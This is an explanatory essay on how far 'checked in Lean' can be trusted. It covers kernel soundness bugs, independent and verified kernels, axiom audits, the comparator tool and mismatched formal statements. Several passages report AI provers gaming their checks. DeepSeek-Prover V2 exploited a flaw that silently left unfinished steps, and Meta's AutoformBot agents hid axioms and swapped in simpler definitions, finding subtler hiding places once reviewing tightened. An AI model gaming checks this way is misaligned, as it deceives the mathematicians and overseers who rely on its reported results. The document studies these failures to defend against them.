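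Judging checkers by the bugs people have found can also mislead. Lean (2026) wrote in slides published in June that disagreement between kernels "exposes bugs that neither would catch alone", which is true and a good reason to have several. But comparing verdicts can't reveal a bug that every kernel shares, so a record of bugs found through disagreement would make a second checker look better than it is. Searches like Selsam's are a fairer test because they don't depend on disagreement. `False` has no valid proof, so a proof of it is evidence of a bug even if every checker accepts it. This kind of adversarial work produced nanoda's worst results.

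Still, a second checker helped. Selsam's two rounds found nine bugs in total in Lean's kernel and runtime, and only one is known to have got past the second checker, nanoda. To fool both checkers with any of the others, an attacker would also have needed a bug in nanoda.

### Why do checkers fail together?

If two checkers each accepted one bad proof in a thousand, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would accept only one bad proof in a million. Engineers once hoped to make critical software reliable in this way, by having separate teams write the same program and comparing the outputs. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether the mistakes are unrelated. Programmers at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, and Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million test inputs. At least two versions failed on 1,255 of those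 inputs, far more than if the failures were independent, because separate programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases.

Lean's kernel has hard cases of this kind. Carneiro names large-number arithmetic, nested inductive types and projections as features that developers added to the kernel for Lean 4. The 2022 bug was in large-number arithmetic, the Collatz bug was in nested inductive types, and both nanoda's July fault and #14807 involved projections. He also observes that soundness bugs tend to occur where the developer "did not even consider the error condition", and a second developer can easily fail to consider it too. When Bailey wrote nanoda's version of the check behind #14807, he may have followed the official code or made the same mistake independently. Either way, writing a separate program in a different language did not prevent the mistake.

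According to the LessWrong post, Lean has no complete mathematical definition of its rules, and they are in effect "whatever the kernel accepts". Someone writing a second kernel may therefore have to consult the first to settle a difficult case, and could copy a bug thinking it was a rule. A complete definition would make such shared mistakes easier to avoid, because every kernel author could work from it.

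lean4lean shares code with the official kernel by design. Carneiro made it a close mirror of the original, so that it does the same things in the same order, and he found that most of the bugs he came across in one were also in the other. He regards this as an advantage, because it means that a proof of lean4lean's correctness would also be strong evidence about the official kernel. But it makes lean4lean a poor second opinion in the meantime. Its treatment of inductive types is a port of the official code, so it inherited the Collatz bug.

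Checkers can also share underlying software. lean4lean is written in Lean, so it normally runs on Lean's runtime, as the official kernel does. Both can also depend on the runtime's library for large numbers, usually GMP. Until August 2026, Lean's portable Linux releases used GMP 6.1.2. According to the August release notes, versions before 6.3.0 have bugs that can make Lean produce wrong results in rare cases. Lean now requires the newer version and limits the size of the numbers its kernel will calculate with.

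All these causes apply even if nobody is trying to deceive anyone. If someone is, the sum at the start of this section is also misleading because bad proofs no longer turn up only at random. An attacker who can study two kernels and try as often as they like can search for a proof that exploits a fault in each, rather than wait for a one-in-a-million accident. The Collatz disproof exploited a fault in each of two kernels, though nobody is sure that anyone planned it.

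The attacker need not be a person. Suppose that a company trains a model to prove theorems and rewards it whenever Lean accepts the result. Finding a bug in the kernel then earns the same reward as finding a proof, and may be easier. This worries Max, one of the two people behind the LessWrong bet. He has put $256 on the prediction that, within a year, an AI-written Lean proof of an important result will pass comparator and withstand at least 48 hours of scrutiny by experienced Lean users before someone finds that it is flawed. (A formal statement that subtly fails to say what it should would also count.)

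Thomas, who writes and reviews software tools for Mathlib, takes the other side. He too expects more soundness bugs, and expects AI models to exploit them. But he doubts that the exploits will stay hidden from people who look for them, because Lean users can examine a proof in so many ways. For example, the faulty definition in the Collatz disproof causes an error when someone writes it out as ordinary source code. An exported proof is also an inert file, so investigators can open it safely and test it however they like.

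Thomas's argument is persuasive for a proof that experts are already examining, but less reassuring for the thousands of AI-written proofs that only automatic checkers will ever examine.

### Kernels that come with a proof

The Lean team first responded by fixing the bugs and adding more checks, some of which guard against mistakes that nobody has made yet. For example, the kernel now checks the computation rules it generates for inductive types, which it previously used unchecked. The team also added tests based on the Collatz bug to the Lean Kernel Arena, where anyone can submit a kernel and compare it with others. New kernels submitted there are therefore tested for the mistake found in the official one.

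In October 2026, Lean 4.35.0 made it easy to run several kernels by introducing a command called `lake check`, which de Moura describes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). The command exports a project and rechecks it inside a sandbox, using the official kernel without the rest of Lean. With the option `--paranoid`, it also runs nanoda, lean4lean, two new kernels called con-leche and con-ron, and a version of the official kernel built to stop when it detects corrupted memory, which is aimed at bugs like #14838. By November, Lean's reference manual (2026) had a chapter on external kernels.

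con-leche is the most interesting of these, because it comes with a formal proof that it is sound. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof, under what de Moura calls "heavy supervision" by Breitner. The theorem is that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. This means that one can interpret every type as a set and every term as a member of its set in such a way that all the rules hold. `False` has no terms, so its set is empty. If con-leche ever accepted a proof of `False`, the proof would have to be a member of the empty set. So con-leche cannot accept one, provided that the set theory is itself consistent.

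For con-leche, this rules out programming mistakes in the kernel, the kind of mistake behind the Collatz bug, #14806 and #14807. Testing can't do that, because it covers only the cases somebody thought of. The extra assurance doesn't make the kernel slower. con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads and executes about 30 per cent fewer instructions than the official kernel.

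The proof doesn't cover the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program, or the runtime beneath it. con-leche is written in Lean, so in principle a bug like #14838 could still affect it. Breitner therefore used AI to translate it into Rust, and used a tool called Aeneas to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. A fault in Lean's runtime is very unlikely to have an exact counterpart in Rust's, so running both checkers gives good protection against faults of this kind. But because they use the same algorithm, any mistake in it about Lean's rules would affect both.

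The argument for con-leche is still partly circular, because Lean's official kernel, which people already had reason to doubt, checked the proof that con-leche is sound. If that kernel has another soundness bug, it could in principle have accepted a faulty proof. The argument for con-ron has the same weakness, because Aeneas also works through Lean.

An honest attempt at the proof is very unlikely to hit a soundness bug by accident, because every bug in the summer's collection needed input built to trigger it. Such bugs are a more serious worry if the author might cheat, and here the author was an AI model. A sceptic can also run the con-leche proof through nanoda, which has a different author and doesn't use Lean's runtime. A faulty proof would then have to get past both kernels. This has happened before: the Collatz disproof got past both when nanoda was out of date, and the false proof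 built on #14807 did because nanoda had the same bug. But it is much less likely to happen again with a proof that the Lean team supervised closely.

Because of the limit that Gödel's theorem sets, no number of further kernels would remove the last assumption, that set theory is consistent.

De Moura expects the verification of lean4lean to be finished within a few months of his October post. The Collatz episode is a good argument for finishing it, because a proof that a program is correct has to cover every case, including those its developer forgot. The proof about lean4lean did not yet cover inductive types when the bug was discovered, and he says that anyone who tried to complete that part would have found the bug. Carneiro's project had already exposed one soundness bug in the official kernel in this way.

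Size is a more practical limit. De Moura says that the current way of running external kernels will not scale to the largest projects. One Lean repository already has more than 50 million lines, and some people are proposing libraries of over a billion. Nobody will read projects of this size in full, so they need a second checker more than most.

### Is too much of Lean in the kernel?

Paulson made a more basic criticism in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic), written after the Collatz disproof. He argued that Lean puts too much into the part that everyone has to trust. He acknowledged that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, and that he could not rule out someone finding a "monstrous" one tomorrow.

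In Isabelle's main logic, a program outside the kernel builds each inductive type from simpler ingredients and proves the expected facts about it. The kernel checks those proofs like any others, so a mistake in that program can't produce a false theorem. Lean's kernel accepts inductive definitions directly and generates the rules for using them. A mistake there can produce a proof of `False`, as happened in July 2026.

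Others suggested after the episode that Lean should restrict metaprogramming (programs that build definitions and proofs), because the bad definition could reach the kernel only that way. De Moura calls this misguided, since an attacker could still write Lean's compiled files directly or tamper with its memory. The kernel itself therefore has to reject bad definitions, wherever they come from. He is surely right, but this also supports Paulson's point, because if nothing outside the kernel can be relied on to filter its input, every feature inside it is another thing that has to be perfect.

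The Lean team appears to accept at least part of the criticism. Arthur Adjedj is renovating the official kernel and working on simpler ones. Breitner has written a tool, lean-inductive-models, that catches both false proofs built on #14806. It is a step towards translating Lean's inductive types into simpler forms that a smaller kernel could check. Moving such features out of the official kernel permanently would be harder, because the developers put several of them there to make Lean faster, and projects running to millions of lines now depend on that speed.

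## What must be inspected before the words "checked in Lean" can be believed?

Even a bug-free kernel would accept files that don't prove what they seem to prove. The kernel receives only finished terms and their types, while a reader sees source code, English comments and a message that the build succeeded. The two can fail to match in five main ways.

| What is wrong | Why the file looks fine | What exposes it |
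|---|---|---|
| A step is unfinished | Lean gives only a warning, which is easy to miss in a long log | An axiom audit |
| The author added an axiom | Theorems that use it look like any others | An axiom audit |
| A symbol or definition has a new meaning | The statement reads as usual | Comparison with a statement in a trusted file |
| Code in the project interferes with the check | Lean itself reports success | Building the project in isolation, then rechecking the exported proof with a separate program |
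| The proof relies on compiled code | The calculation looks like part of the proof | An axiom audit |

### Listing the axioms

An axiom audit lists every assumption on which a formal proof rests. Lean's command `#print axioms` does this for a single theorem by checking every lemma its proof uses, directly or indirectly. In ordinary mathematics the list should contain only the three standard axioms. A `sorry` also shows up, because Lean fills the gap with a special axiom. The list stays short however long the proof is. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT audited the 17-million-line Riemann proof and found that its five main theorems use only those three axioms.

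In September 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits published a very short Lean "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, for which Anthropic had needed 13 million lines. According to the firm's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, the fault was in a function that extracts part of a string, not in the kernel. Lean had a logical definition of this function and a faster compiled version. For a part located far beyond the end of the string, the definition gave an empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole string. The firm had Lean compute the same part both ways, proving with the definition that it was empty and with the compiled version that it contained the words "a truly marvelous proof". This contradiction was enough to prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

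Lean displayed blue ticks beside the result, but the axiom audit listed a fourth axiom. Its name showed that the proof relied on the unchecked output of a compiled calculation. Lean's developers merged a first fix about three hours after the firm reported the problem and removed the remaining mismatch within five days.

An extra axiom of this kind is a reason to look further, but it doesn't show that anyone cheated. The Lean proofs that the AI company Harmonic announced for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad also relied on compiled calculations. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, went through them by hand and concluded that they were fine, though a bit scary because running them set off internal errors. Niels Voss recounts this in his history of such incidents, compiled for Jason Rute's forum thread *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (2025).

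The `#print axioms` audit runs inside Lean, so hostile code in the same project can change what it prints. It has also had bugs, including one that made it miss axioms after an earlier error. For a proof from an untrusted source, the audit should therefore run on an exported copy.

### When plus means times

An axiom audit can't detect a misleading theorem statement. In *A better Lean checker* (2025), Rute gave a two-line example. The first line makes the plus sign mean multiplication within that file. The second states and proves that 1 + 0 = 0, which is true there because 1 × 0 = 0. The file built without errors, passed the audit, and passed lean4checker, a tool that runs compiled proofs through the kernel again. When Rute displayed the theorem in Lean, it appeared as 1 + 0 = 0.

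The file doesn't prove anything false, so a better kernel would not have helped. Anyone who read both lines would notice the trick, but the Riemann proof has 175,187 files, and a redefinition could be in any of them. The practical remedy is to take the statement from a source the proof's author could not edit, and check that the proof proves that statement.

### Provers that learned to use a loophole

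A week before Rute wrote, on 30 April 2025, Wang Jingting noticed a more serious case. Some of the proofs published with DeepSeek-Prover V2, an AI system that writes Lean, were not proofs. They used an old version of Lean in which a tactic that searches the library for a useful theorem could fail and leave a `sorry` behind without warning. The model had found and used this flaw.

Voss thinks an axiom audit would have caught the problem. Rute points out that lean4checker would not have, because it rechecks only what is in the compiled file, and Lean had never added the theorem to that file.

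DeepSeek trained its model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each proof that Lean accepted. As Rute says, this can go wrong without the model being devious. A model that tries millions of things will stumble on some flaw, and training then teaches it to use the flaw again. The DeepSeek proofs made Lean skip a theorem by using an everyday tactic. Until then, people had believed that only unusual code could do this.

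It is less clear how much harm the loophole did. Chris Bailey, who wrote nanoda, found it interesting that the model hadn't learned to use it everywhere. Rute also mentions AI developers who were surprised to find that `sorry` has synonyms, and he presumes that their models had found them first. But Rute said in December 2025 that such exploits had been rare. DeepSeek's is the only well-documented case of a trained prover using one, so it is good evidence that this can happen but little evidence of how often it does.

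Lean's developers had already removed the flaw, apparently by accident, in a version that DeepSeek wasn't using. The case had more effect on how people check AI-written proofs than on Lean itself. Rute asked for an official tool that would compare a proof with a reference statement, and wanted any failure of the tool to be treated as seriously as a kernel bug. By October the Lean FRO had such a tool, called comparator. Voss guesses that Rute's request helped inspire it, but the tool's documentation, Reservoir's *Comparator*, says the developers built it for a series of AI mathematics competitions whose organisers needed a trustworthy judge.

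### How comparator works

comparator needs two files. The challenge file states the theorem and has `sorry` where the proof should be. It must come from the reader or from someone the reader trusts. The solution file comes from whoever claims to have a proof, and comparator treats it as potentially hostile. The reader also lists the theorems to check and the axioms to allow. comparator then does the following.

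1. It builds the challenge file and exports the result.
2. It builds the solution in a sandbox, which stops the solution's code from writing to almost anything outside the project's build folder.
3. A separate program, also in a sandbox, exports the solution's finished terms. comparator never loads the compiled files directly, because a specially made one could corrupt its memory.
4. It compares the two exports. The statement of each theorem must match exactly, and so must every definition on which the statement depends, directly or indirectly.
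5. It checks that the proofs use only the allowed axioms.
6. It runs the whole solution through Lean's kernel and, if the reader asks for it, through nanoda as well.

Rute's file would fail at step 4, because plus means addition in the challenge file. DeepSeek's false proofs would also fail, since comparator rejects a solution if the theorem is missing or depends on `sorry`. The reader has to read only the challenge file, not the solution.

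Henrik Böving, who wrote comparator, said in *FRO's new verifier* (2025) that its core logic took just 176 lines of code. Nearly everything else isolates the solution from the check. The guarantee holds only if the sandbox works and at least one of the kernels has no soundness bug that the proof exploits. The reader also must not have built the solution on the same machine beforehand, because its code could have altered the challenge file.

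Some problems require an answer as well as a proof, so the challenge file leaves a blank for the solver to fill in. Suppose the problem is to decide whether the Riemann Hypothesis is true or false. A solver could fill the blank with "the Riemann Hypothesis" and prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself. Every step is valid, and comparator accepts the proof. The documentation therefore tells users to have a person or another program check any answer a solver fills in.

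SafeVerify is an older tool that, like comparator, compares a submission with a reference file, reruns the proof through the kernel and checks the axioms. But it reads compiled files directly, which comparator avoids. A forum member called GasStationManager built it for a website where people submit programs along with proofs that they work. In May 2025, Carneiro noticed that it accepted any file that the submission imported without checking it, so a cheat could have put anything in a second file. That didn't matter on the website, which accepted one file at a time, but most large AI-written proofs have thousands of files. According to its page on Reservoir, SafeVerify also doesn't look for keywords that swap a definition for outside code, and users should search for those separately.

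comparator has since become the usual choice. Anthropic called it "the standard validation tool" in August 2026, and Lean's public leaderboard for AI systems uses it to verify submissions. It is not convenient, however. When Rute tried it in December 2025, he found the sandbox "quite onerous" to install, partly because it works only on Linux.

Comparator is also too slow for training, which is where the DeepSeek loophole arose. In October 2025 it took 20 seconds to check one proof, because it rechecked Mathlib each time. Böving guessed that training would need an answer within about a second, since expensive processors sit idle while they wait. Others asked for a fast mode that would skip rechecking Mathlib. Böving refused, because he wanted "comparator accepted it" to have only one meaning. Developers who find it too slow therefore have to use weaker checks during training, and their models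 may learn to exploit whatever those checks miss. Running comparator on the final results won't prevent that, but it should stop most of the resulting false proofs from reaching readers.

### Buzzard's four questions

In his Xena post of 12 November 2026, Kevin Buzzard set out four questions to ask about a Lean project, particularly one written by AI. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* lists them all:

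- Is the statement the right one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove exactly that statement?
- Does it exploit some flaw in Lean?

The question about compiling can be the hardest to answer without a large computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put the code in a sandbox, in case it deleted his files, and quickly ran out of memory. He told the company that he couldn't make any claims about the work until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled there.

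Eight days after Buzzard's post, people applied the questions to the Riemann proof. The first was easy to answer because the statement came from Mathlib. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported file, and Xataka reports that an isolated rebuild at MIT matched it byte for byte. According to the joint statement printed by IT之家, volunteers answered the third question by writing a new file that contained only the statement and imported only Mathlib. They then compared it with Alpöge's theorem using comparator and a similar function in con-leche. For the fourth, they ran several kernels, including nanoda, which took 28 minutes on 80 threads.

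OpenAI's release of 722 papers got much less attention than this. Buzzard wrote that for many of the papers with Lean code, nobody had yet answered all four questions. He had no reason to think any of the tests would fail, and nothing was stopping people from running them. Until somebody does, "checked in Lean" means only that OpenAI's own build succeeded. OpenAI put at least some of its formal statements in a folder called `ComparatorChallenges`, which should make the comparison easier to run. But if OpenAI wrote both the challenge and the proof, a match shows only that the company was consistent, so an outsider still has to read the challenge. Böving calls it "an easy trap" to generate challenge files automatically from an untrusted source.

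### A checklist for readers

Someone who doesn't use Lean can still follow these steps by asking the authors or looking for a report by people unconnected with them.

1. Find the name of the main theorem in the code. If nobody can point to it, there is nothing to check yet.
2. Find a challenge file that states this theorem and imports as little as possible beyond Mathlib. It is best if someone other than the author of the proof wrote the statement, ideally before the proof existed.
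3. **Read the statement. No tool can do this step.** Compare it with the claim in English, and look up every definition that isn't in Mathlib. A reader who can't do this needs a mathematician who knows Lean, and should ask which definitions that person actually read.
4. Run comparator on a machine that has never built the solution. Allow only the three standard axioms, and turn on nanoda.
5. If the proof needs another axiom, find out what it assumes and who has justified it. If the axiom comes from compiled code, ask whether the kernel could do the calculation instead.
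6. Make sure that the checkers were up to date, and rerun them on the exported proof if anyone has since fixed a soundness bug.
7. If the project is too big for an ordinary computer, look for several unconnected people who built it and got identical exports.

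## Does the formal statement say what its author meant?

The kernel cannot check whether a formal statement is the intended one, because the intended meaning is in an English sentence or in the author's head, not in the code. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a set of university lecture notes, therefore separates translating a statement into Lean from finding a proof of it, two jobs that people often treat as one.

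A plausible Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem in Buzzard's Xena post states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ* for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* at least 3. Lean accepts this as well-formed, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

A mistake that makes the formal statement false is fairly safe. Unless Lean has a soundness bug, nobody can prove the statement, so the author will eventually find out. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous, because Lean accepts the proof and the author gets no warning.

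### Common causes of mismatch

In Lean, division has to return a value for every pair of numbers, including when the divisor is zero. Mathlib makes the answer 0 in that case, which allows this theorem:

```
example : ∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0 := ⟨0, by simp⟩
```

In ordinary mathematics, no real number *x* satisfies 1/*x* = 0, but in Lean, *x* = 0 does. Lean's division sign stands for a function that agrees with ordinary division when the divisor isn't zero and returns 0 when it is, so this doesn't make Lean inconsistent. The convention saves authors from proving that a divisor is nonzero every time they write a fraction. It causes trouble only when a reader assumes that the divisor of a fraction in a Lean statement must be nonzero. Mathlib has similar defaults elsewhere, such as giving 0 as the least element of an empty set of natural numbers.

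In proof assistants such as Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Suppose a problem asks for a proof that *a*² + *b*² − 2*ab* is never negative. The usual proof rewrites the expression as (*a* − *b*)². If the translator declares *a* and *b* as natural numbers, there is nothing left to prove, because no natural number is negative.

The order of "for every" and "there exists" also matters. Compare two attempts to state that a function *f* never rises above some fixed ceiling:

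```
∃ C, ∀ x, f x ≤ C
∀ x, ∃ C, f x ≤ C
```

The top line is correct because it requires one ceiling *C* that works for every *x*. The bottom line allows a different *C* for each *x*, so every function satisfies it, since *C* can be *f*(*x*) itself.

A theorem can also have hypotheses that nothing satisfies. The lecture notes give the example of a number *p* that is prime and equal to 4. No such number exists, so any conclusion about *p* follows. Logicians call such a theorem vacuous. The contradiction is obvious here, but it is much harder to see when it arises from five technical conditions in different files.

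Finally, the statement may be fine but depend on a wrong definition. Suppose an author defines a prime as a number that no number strictly between 1 and itself divides. This plausible definition wrongly makes 1 a prime. "Every natural number has a prime factor" is false in ordinary mathematics, because 1 has none, but the faulty definition makes it a theorem. A reader who looks only at the theorem will see no sign of the error except that the statement is false under the usual definition.

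### A number that doesn't exist

A default value can hide the fact that a text refers to an object that doesn't exist. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) imagine a textbook that defines *n* as the least natural number for which a certain equation has no solution. The textbook then sets *r* = 1/(*n* + 1) and states that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1.

For their worked case, they choose the equation *x* + *y* − *n* = 0, where *x* and *y* must be natural numbers. It always has a solution, namely *x* = *n* and *y* = 0. There is therefore no least *n* without a solution, and the textbook hasn't defined *r* at all. Their Lean translation compiles anyway. Slightly simplified, it looks like this:

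```
def NoSolution (n : ℕ) : Prop := ∀ x y : ℕ, x + y ≠ n

noncomputable def leastN : ℕ := sInf {n | NoSolution n}

noncomputable def r : ℚ := 1 / (leastN + 1)

theorem expand : (r + 1)^2 = r^2 + 2*r + 1 := by ring
```

`NoSolution n` means that no two natural numbers add up to *n*. The next definition uses `sInf`, Mathlib's function for the least element of a set. (`noncomputable` only means that Lean won't generate a program to calculate the value.) The set is empty, so `sInf` returns 0, which makes `leastN` 0 and `r` 1. The tactic `ring` then proves the identity, as it would for any number.

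Every step is valid, and the identity holds for 1, but the textbook's assumption that *n* exists is missing. The harm is slight here because the conclusion is true of every number. It would be serious if the next theorem used `leastN` as though it had the property in its definition.

### Why no algorithm can catch every case

Bastounis and colleagues then ask whether an AI translator could always recognise such a text and refuse to translate it. They take a list of all polynomials with integer coefficients in at least ten variables, one of which is *n*. For each polynomial, the translator must decide whether some value of *n* leaves it with no natural-number root in the remaining variables. They prove that no algorithm decides this correctly for every polynomial on the list.

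The proof uses a theorem about whole-number equations. For any computer program, there is a polynomial with at most nine unknowns besides *n* that has a whole-number root exactly when the program stops on input *n*. For this polynomial, the textbook's number exists exactly when the program runs forever on some input. A translator that always recognised undefined numbers could therefore tell whether any given program stops on every input. This is harder than the halting problem, which asks whether a program stops on one given input and which no algorithm can solve. Even a machine that had the answers to the halting problem could not do it.

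In a second theorem, Bastounis and colleagues use definitions with longer alternations of "for every" and "there exists" to construct cases at every higher level of difficulty that logicians distinguish. They summarise this by calling faithful AI translation "harder than any computational problem".

That summary goes well beyond what a reader can apply to an actual Lean file. The theorems show that any translator that always gives a verdict will be wrong about some definition. But few textbooks define a number by whether an arbitrary program runs forever, and the theorems don't show how often translators are wrong about definitions that mathematicians actually write.

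A translator can also avoid the problem by including the existence of *n* in the formal statement. In the example, the theorem would then claim that a least *n* exists and that the identity holds for the resulting *r*. This is false, so no proof would succeed. The translator needn't know in advance whether *n* exists, because that question is left to the search for a proof. Bastounis and colleagues require more of their ideal translator, which must decide whether the text is meaningful before translating it.

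### How often do real statements go wrong?

The best figures come from miniF2F, a widely used set of 488 competition and textbook problems, each stated in English and in a formal language. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) compared the English and Lean versions by hand in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*. They found discrepancies in more than half of the problems and corrected over 300 Lean statements.

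Mistakes in the formal statements made 16 of the benchmark's problems unprovable and another 169 easier than the originals, 81 of them drastically easier. The unprovable statements had slips such as missing brackets or the wrong Mathlib function. Of the easier ones, some omitted part of the question, some added a helpful assumption, and some covered only non-negative numbers when the problem concerned all real numbers.

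Those mistakes inflated the scores of AI provers. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B proved 66 of the 81 drastically simplified problems. When Ospanov and colleagues restored the intended difficulty, it proved 44. The 66 proofs that Lean had accepted did prove their formal statements, but a competition judge would have given many of them little or no credit.

"More than half" overstates the rate of serious mistakes, because some discrepancies were in the English and others were deliberate conveniences, such as including the answer in the Lean statement when the competition asked students to find it. The figure also doesn't apply directly to other collections. PutnamBench contains problems from the Putnam competition, while Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures contains open problems. A mistake in an open problem can be harder to notice because there is no known proof to test the statement against.

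Erdős problem 124 is a well-known example of an open problem that turned out to be easier than intended. It asks whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of distinct powers of certain bases, such as 3, 4 and 7. In late 2025 Harmonic's AI system Aristotle proved a version in Lean that lets the sum use 1, the zeroth power of each base. An earlier paper by Erdős and three co-authors had asked the harder question, which excludes the 1s. In that version the bases must have no common factor, because if they were all multiples of 3, for instance, every sum would be too. Erdős had later worded the problem loosely, and the Lean statement was a fair translation of his published wording. Aristotle's proof was valid but did not settle the harder question. Comparing a formal statement with one English sentence may therefore not be enough, because the sentence itself can be wrong.

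Ospanov and colleagues also measured how well two specialised AI systems, Herald and Kimina, translate the miniF2F problems into Lean. They compared an automated judge's verdicts on the translations with those of Lean experts. The judge used one model to translate each Lean statement back into English and another to compare the result with the original problem. The table gives the share of translations that the judge and the experts each accepted on the original benchmark's test problems.

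| Translator | Attempts per problem | Accepted by the automated judge | Accepted by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herald | 128 | 97.5% | 62.7% |
| Kimina | 128 | 98.4% | 90.6% |
| Herald | 1 | 49.6% | 55.3% |
| Kimina | 1 | 58.6% | 88.1% |

With 128 attempts, the judge accepted almost everything. Part of the gap may come from the test itself, because people checked only the first translation that compiled, whereas the judge seems to have had up to 128 chances to find one it would accept. With a single attempt, the judge was stricter than the people. It therefore seems more erratic than lenient, and it will eventually approve a bad translation if a system keeps submitting new ones. Both translators date from 2025 or earlier, so newer systems may well do better.

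People's verdicts can also be wrong, or can answer a slightly different question. *SemantEq* (2026) used 1,303 pairs of Lean statements from an existing benchmark, in which people had already labelled whether one statement in each pair was faithful to the English original. *SemantEq* reviewed the pairs with a positive label, asking instead whether the two Lean statements were equivalent, and changed 102 labels to negative. Some changes may reflect the different question rather than mistakes by the original labellers. The new labels also favour the tool being tested, because 88 of the 102 changes came from reviews prompted by the tool's failure to accept the pair. *SemantEq* reports results for both sets of labels.

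### Meta's 26 textbooks

The largest dispute so far over whether formal statements match their originals concerns a project at Meta. In *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*, Rammal, Patel and colleagues (2026) describe AutoformBot, a system of thousands of AI agents that translated 26 textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. They counted 2,855 of the books' 4,007 target statements, or 71 per cent, as successfully formalized.

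The count of 2,855 depends on verdicts by AI models. One model scored each statement from 0 to 5 for faithfulness, another scored the proof, and a third scored the quality of the code. To count as a success, a statement needed at least 3 on each. The instructions included rules to prevent generous marking, such as a maximum score of 2 if a judge described a discrepancy as "significant" or "notable". A statement could count even if its proof relied on another target statement whose own proof was unfinished, so the count is not the number of theorems with complete proofs.

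Rammal and colleagues admit that their agents cheated. Some hid axioms deep in the code. Others replaced the definition of a difficult object, such as a manifold (a curved space of any dimension), with a much simpler one, which could change the meaning of every statement that depended on it. Stricter reviewing reduced the cheating, but the agents then found subtler ways to hide axioms.

Members of the Lean community were scathing in forum comments that Bastounis and colleagues quote. Jack McCarthy looked at a book for which the paper claimed 56 per cent and concluded that "0% of the statements here are accurately formalized". Brian Nugent examined the algebraic geometry book, for which the claim was about 60 per cent, and found that the system had proved exactly what was already in Mathlib and failed on everything else. He called the claim to have formalized the book "simply lying". Christian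 Merten disputed that the project had produced anything useful in this area.

Yet when Rammal and colleagues asked mathematicians who knew Lean to review the Lean version of Richard Stanley's book on algebraic combinatorics, the reviewers marked most items "Ok". They found two axioms in place of missing results, and a lemma that assumed a formula it should have proved. They also found that the Lean version added a condition needed to make one of the book's theorems true. Rammal and colleagues take the review as support for their automated judges.

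The two sides looked at different books. Stanley's had one of the highest scores, with 37 of 39 statements counted as formalized, while the critics chose books with much lower scores. Neither the critics' brief verdicts on individual books nor a favourable review of one of the best results gives an error rate for the whole library. But it's hard to rely on the 71 per cent when an expert who looked through one book could not find a single accurate statement.

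In June slides by Rammal, Meta (2026) listed working with Lean experts on "faithfulness checking, anti-cheating and quality control" among the project's next steps. This doesn't answer the specific criticisms, but it acknowledges that the project needed more expert checking.

### Do the remedies work?

Model judges are the cheapest remedy and the only one that can easily keep up with AI translators. But a judge may overlook the same things as the translator, particularly if both are the same model. By default, AutoformBot used Claude Opus 4.6 both to write the Lean and to judge it.

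More detailed instructions do not solve the problem. *Fyan* (2026) tested a structured audit in which a model lists the differences between the English and Lean statements and decides whether each is a permitted conversion. On 300 statements, the audit missed 46 that were unfaithful. In all 46, the model recorded a difference but wrongly classed it as permitted. The audit gave its top grade to only six statements, all of them faithful, so a user who accepted only that grade would have to reject nearly everything.

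The list of differences is still useful to a human reviewer. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) points out that a single verdict on a whole statement doesn't show which part is wrong. A reviewer who knows that the translator changed real numbers to natural numbers can judge that change in seconds.

Translating a formal statement back into English lets someone who doesn't know Lean compare it with the original. The table above shows how unreliable this can be when models do both the translation and the comparison. Even if a person does the comparison, the translation can hide the fault. In the example of the missing number, a natural translation of `sInf {n | NoSolution n}` is "the least *n* for which there is no solution". This is what the textbook had, so the comparison wouldn't reveal the default value. Back-translation is more likely to catch a mistake that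 is visible in the wording, such as a missing condition.

An advantage of proving two independent formalizations equivalent is that the kernel can check the proof. Attempting the proof would expose a mistake made in only one of them, such as allowing zero in Fermat's Last Theorem. This helps less if both translators make the same mistake, as separate programmers often do. Failure to find a proof is also weak evidence that the statements differ, because their equivalence may just be hard to prove.

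Another problem is that any two proved theorems are logically equivalent, since two statements are equivalent if each implies the other. Bastounis and colleagues give the example of a translator that replaces "there are infinitely many odd numbers" with "there are infinitely many prime numbers". Both statements are true, and Lean would accept a proof of their equivalence that simply proves each one from scratch. An equivalence check is therefore informative only if it limits proofs to short conversions of one statement into the other.

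Test lemmas are small facts that should hold if a definition is right. For the faulty definition of a prime, an author could try to prove that 2 is prime and that 1 and 4 are not, and the proof for 1 would fail. For the missing number, the obvious test is to prove that `leastN` has the property that defines it, but the opposite can be proved in Lean, since `leastN` + 0 = `leastN` is a solution. For a theorem with suspicious hypotheses, the test is to construct one example that satisfies all of them. No such example exists if the hypotheses require a prime equal to 4.

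These tests take little effort to write, and the kernel checks them. They would have caught several of the mistakes described in this section, but only if someone had thought of the right test. AutoformBot automatically looked for some similar warning signs, such as a newly defined structure with no examples in the project, but the critics still found serious faults in its output.

People compare other remedies with having an expert read the statement. Buzzard thinks this is easy for most statements if the reader knows both Lean and the mathematics. But experts used the miniF2F statements for years without reading each one closely enough. Some statements are also very long, counting their definitions. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions and other code that are not yet in Mathlib.

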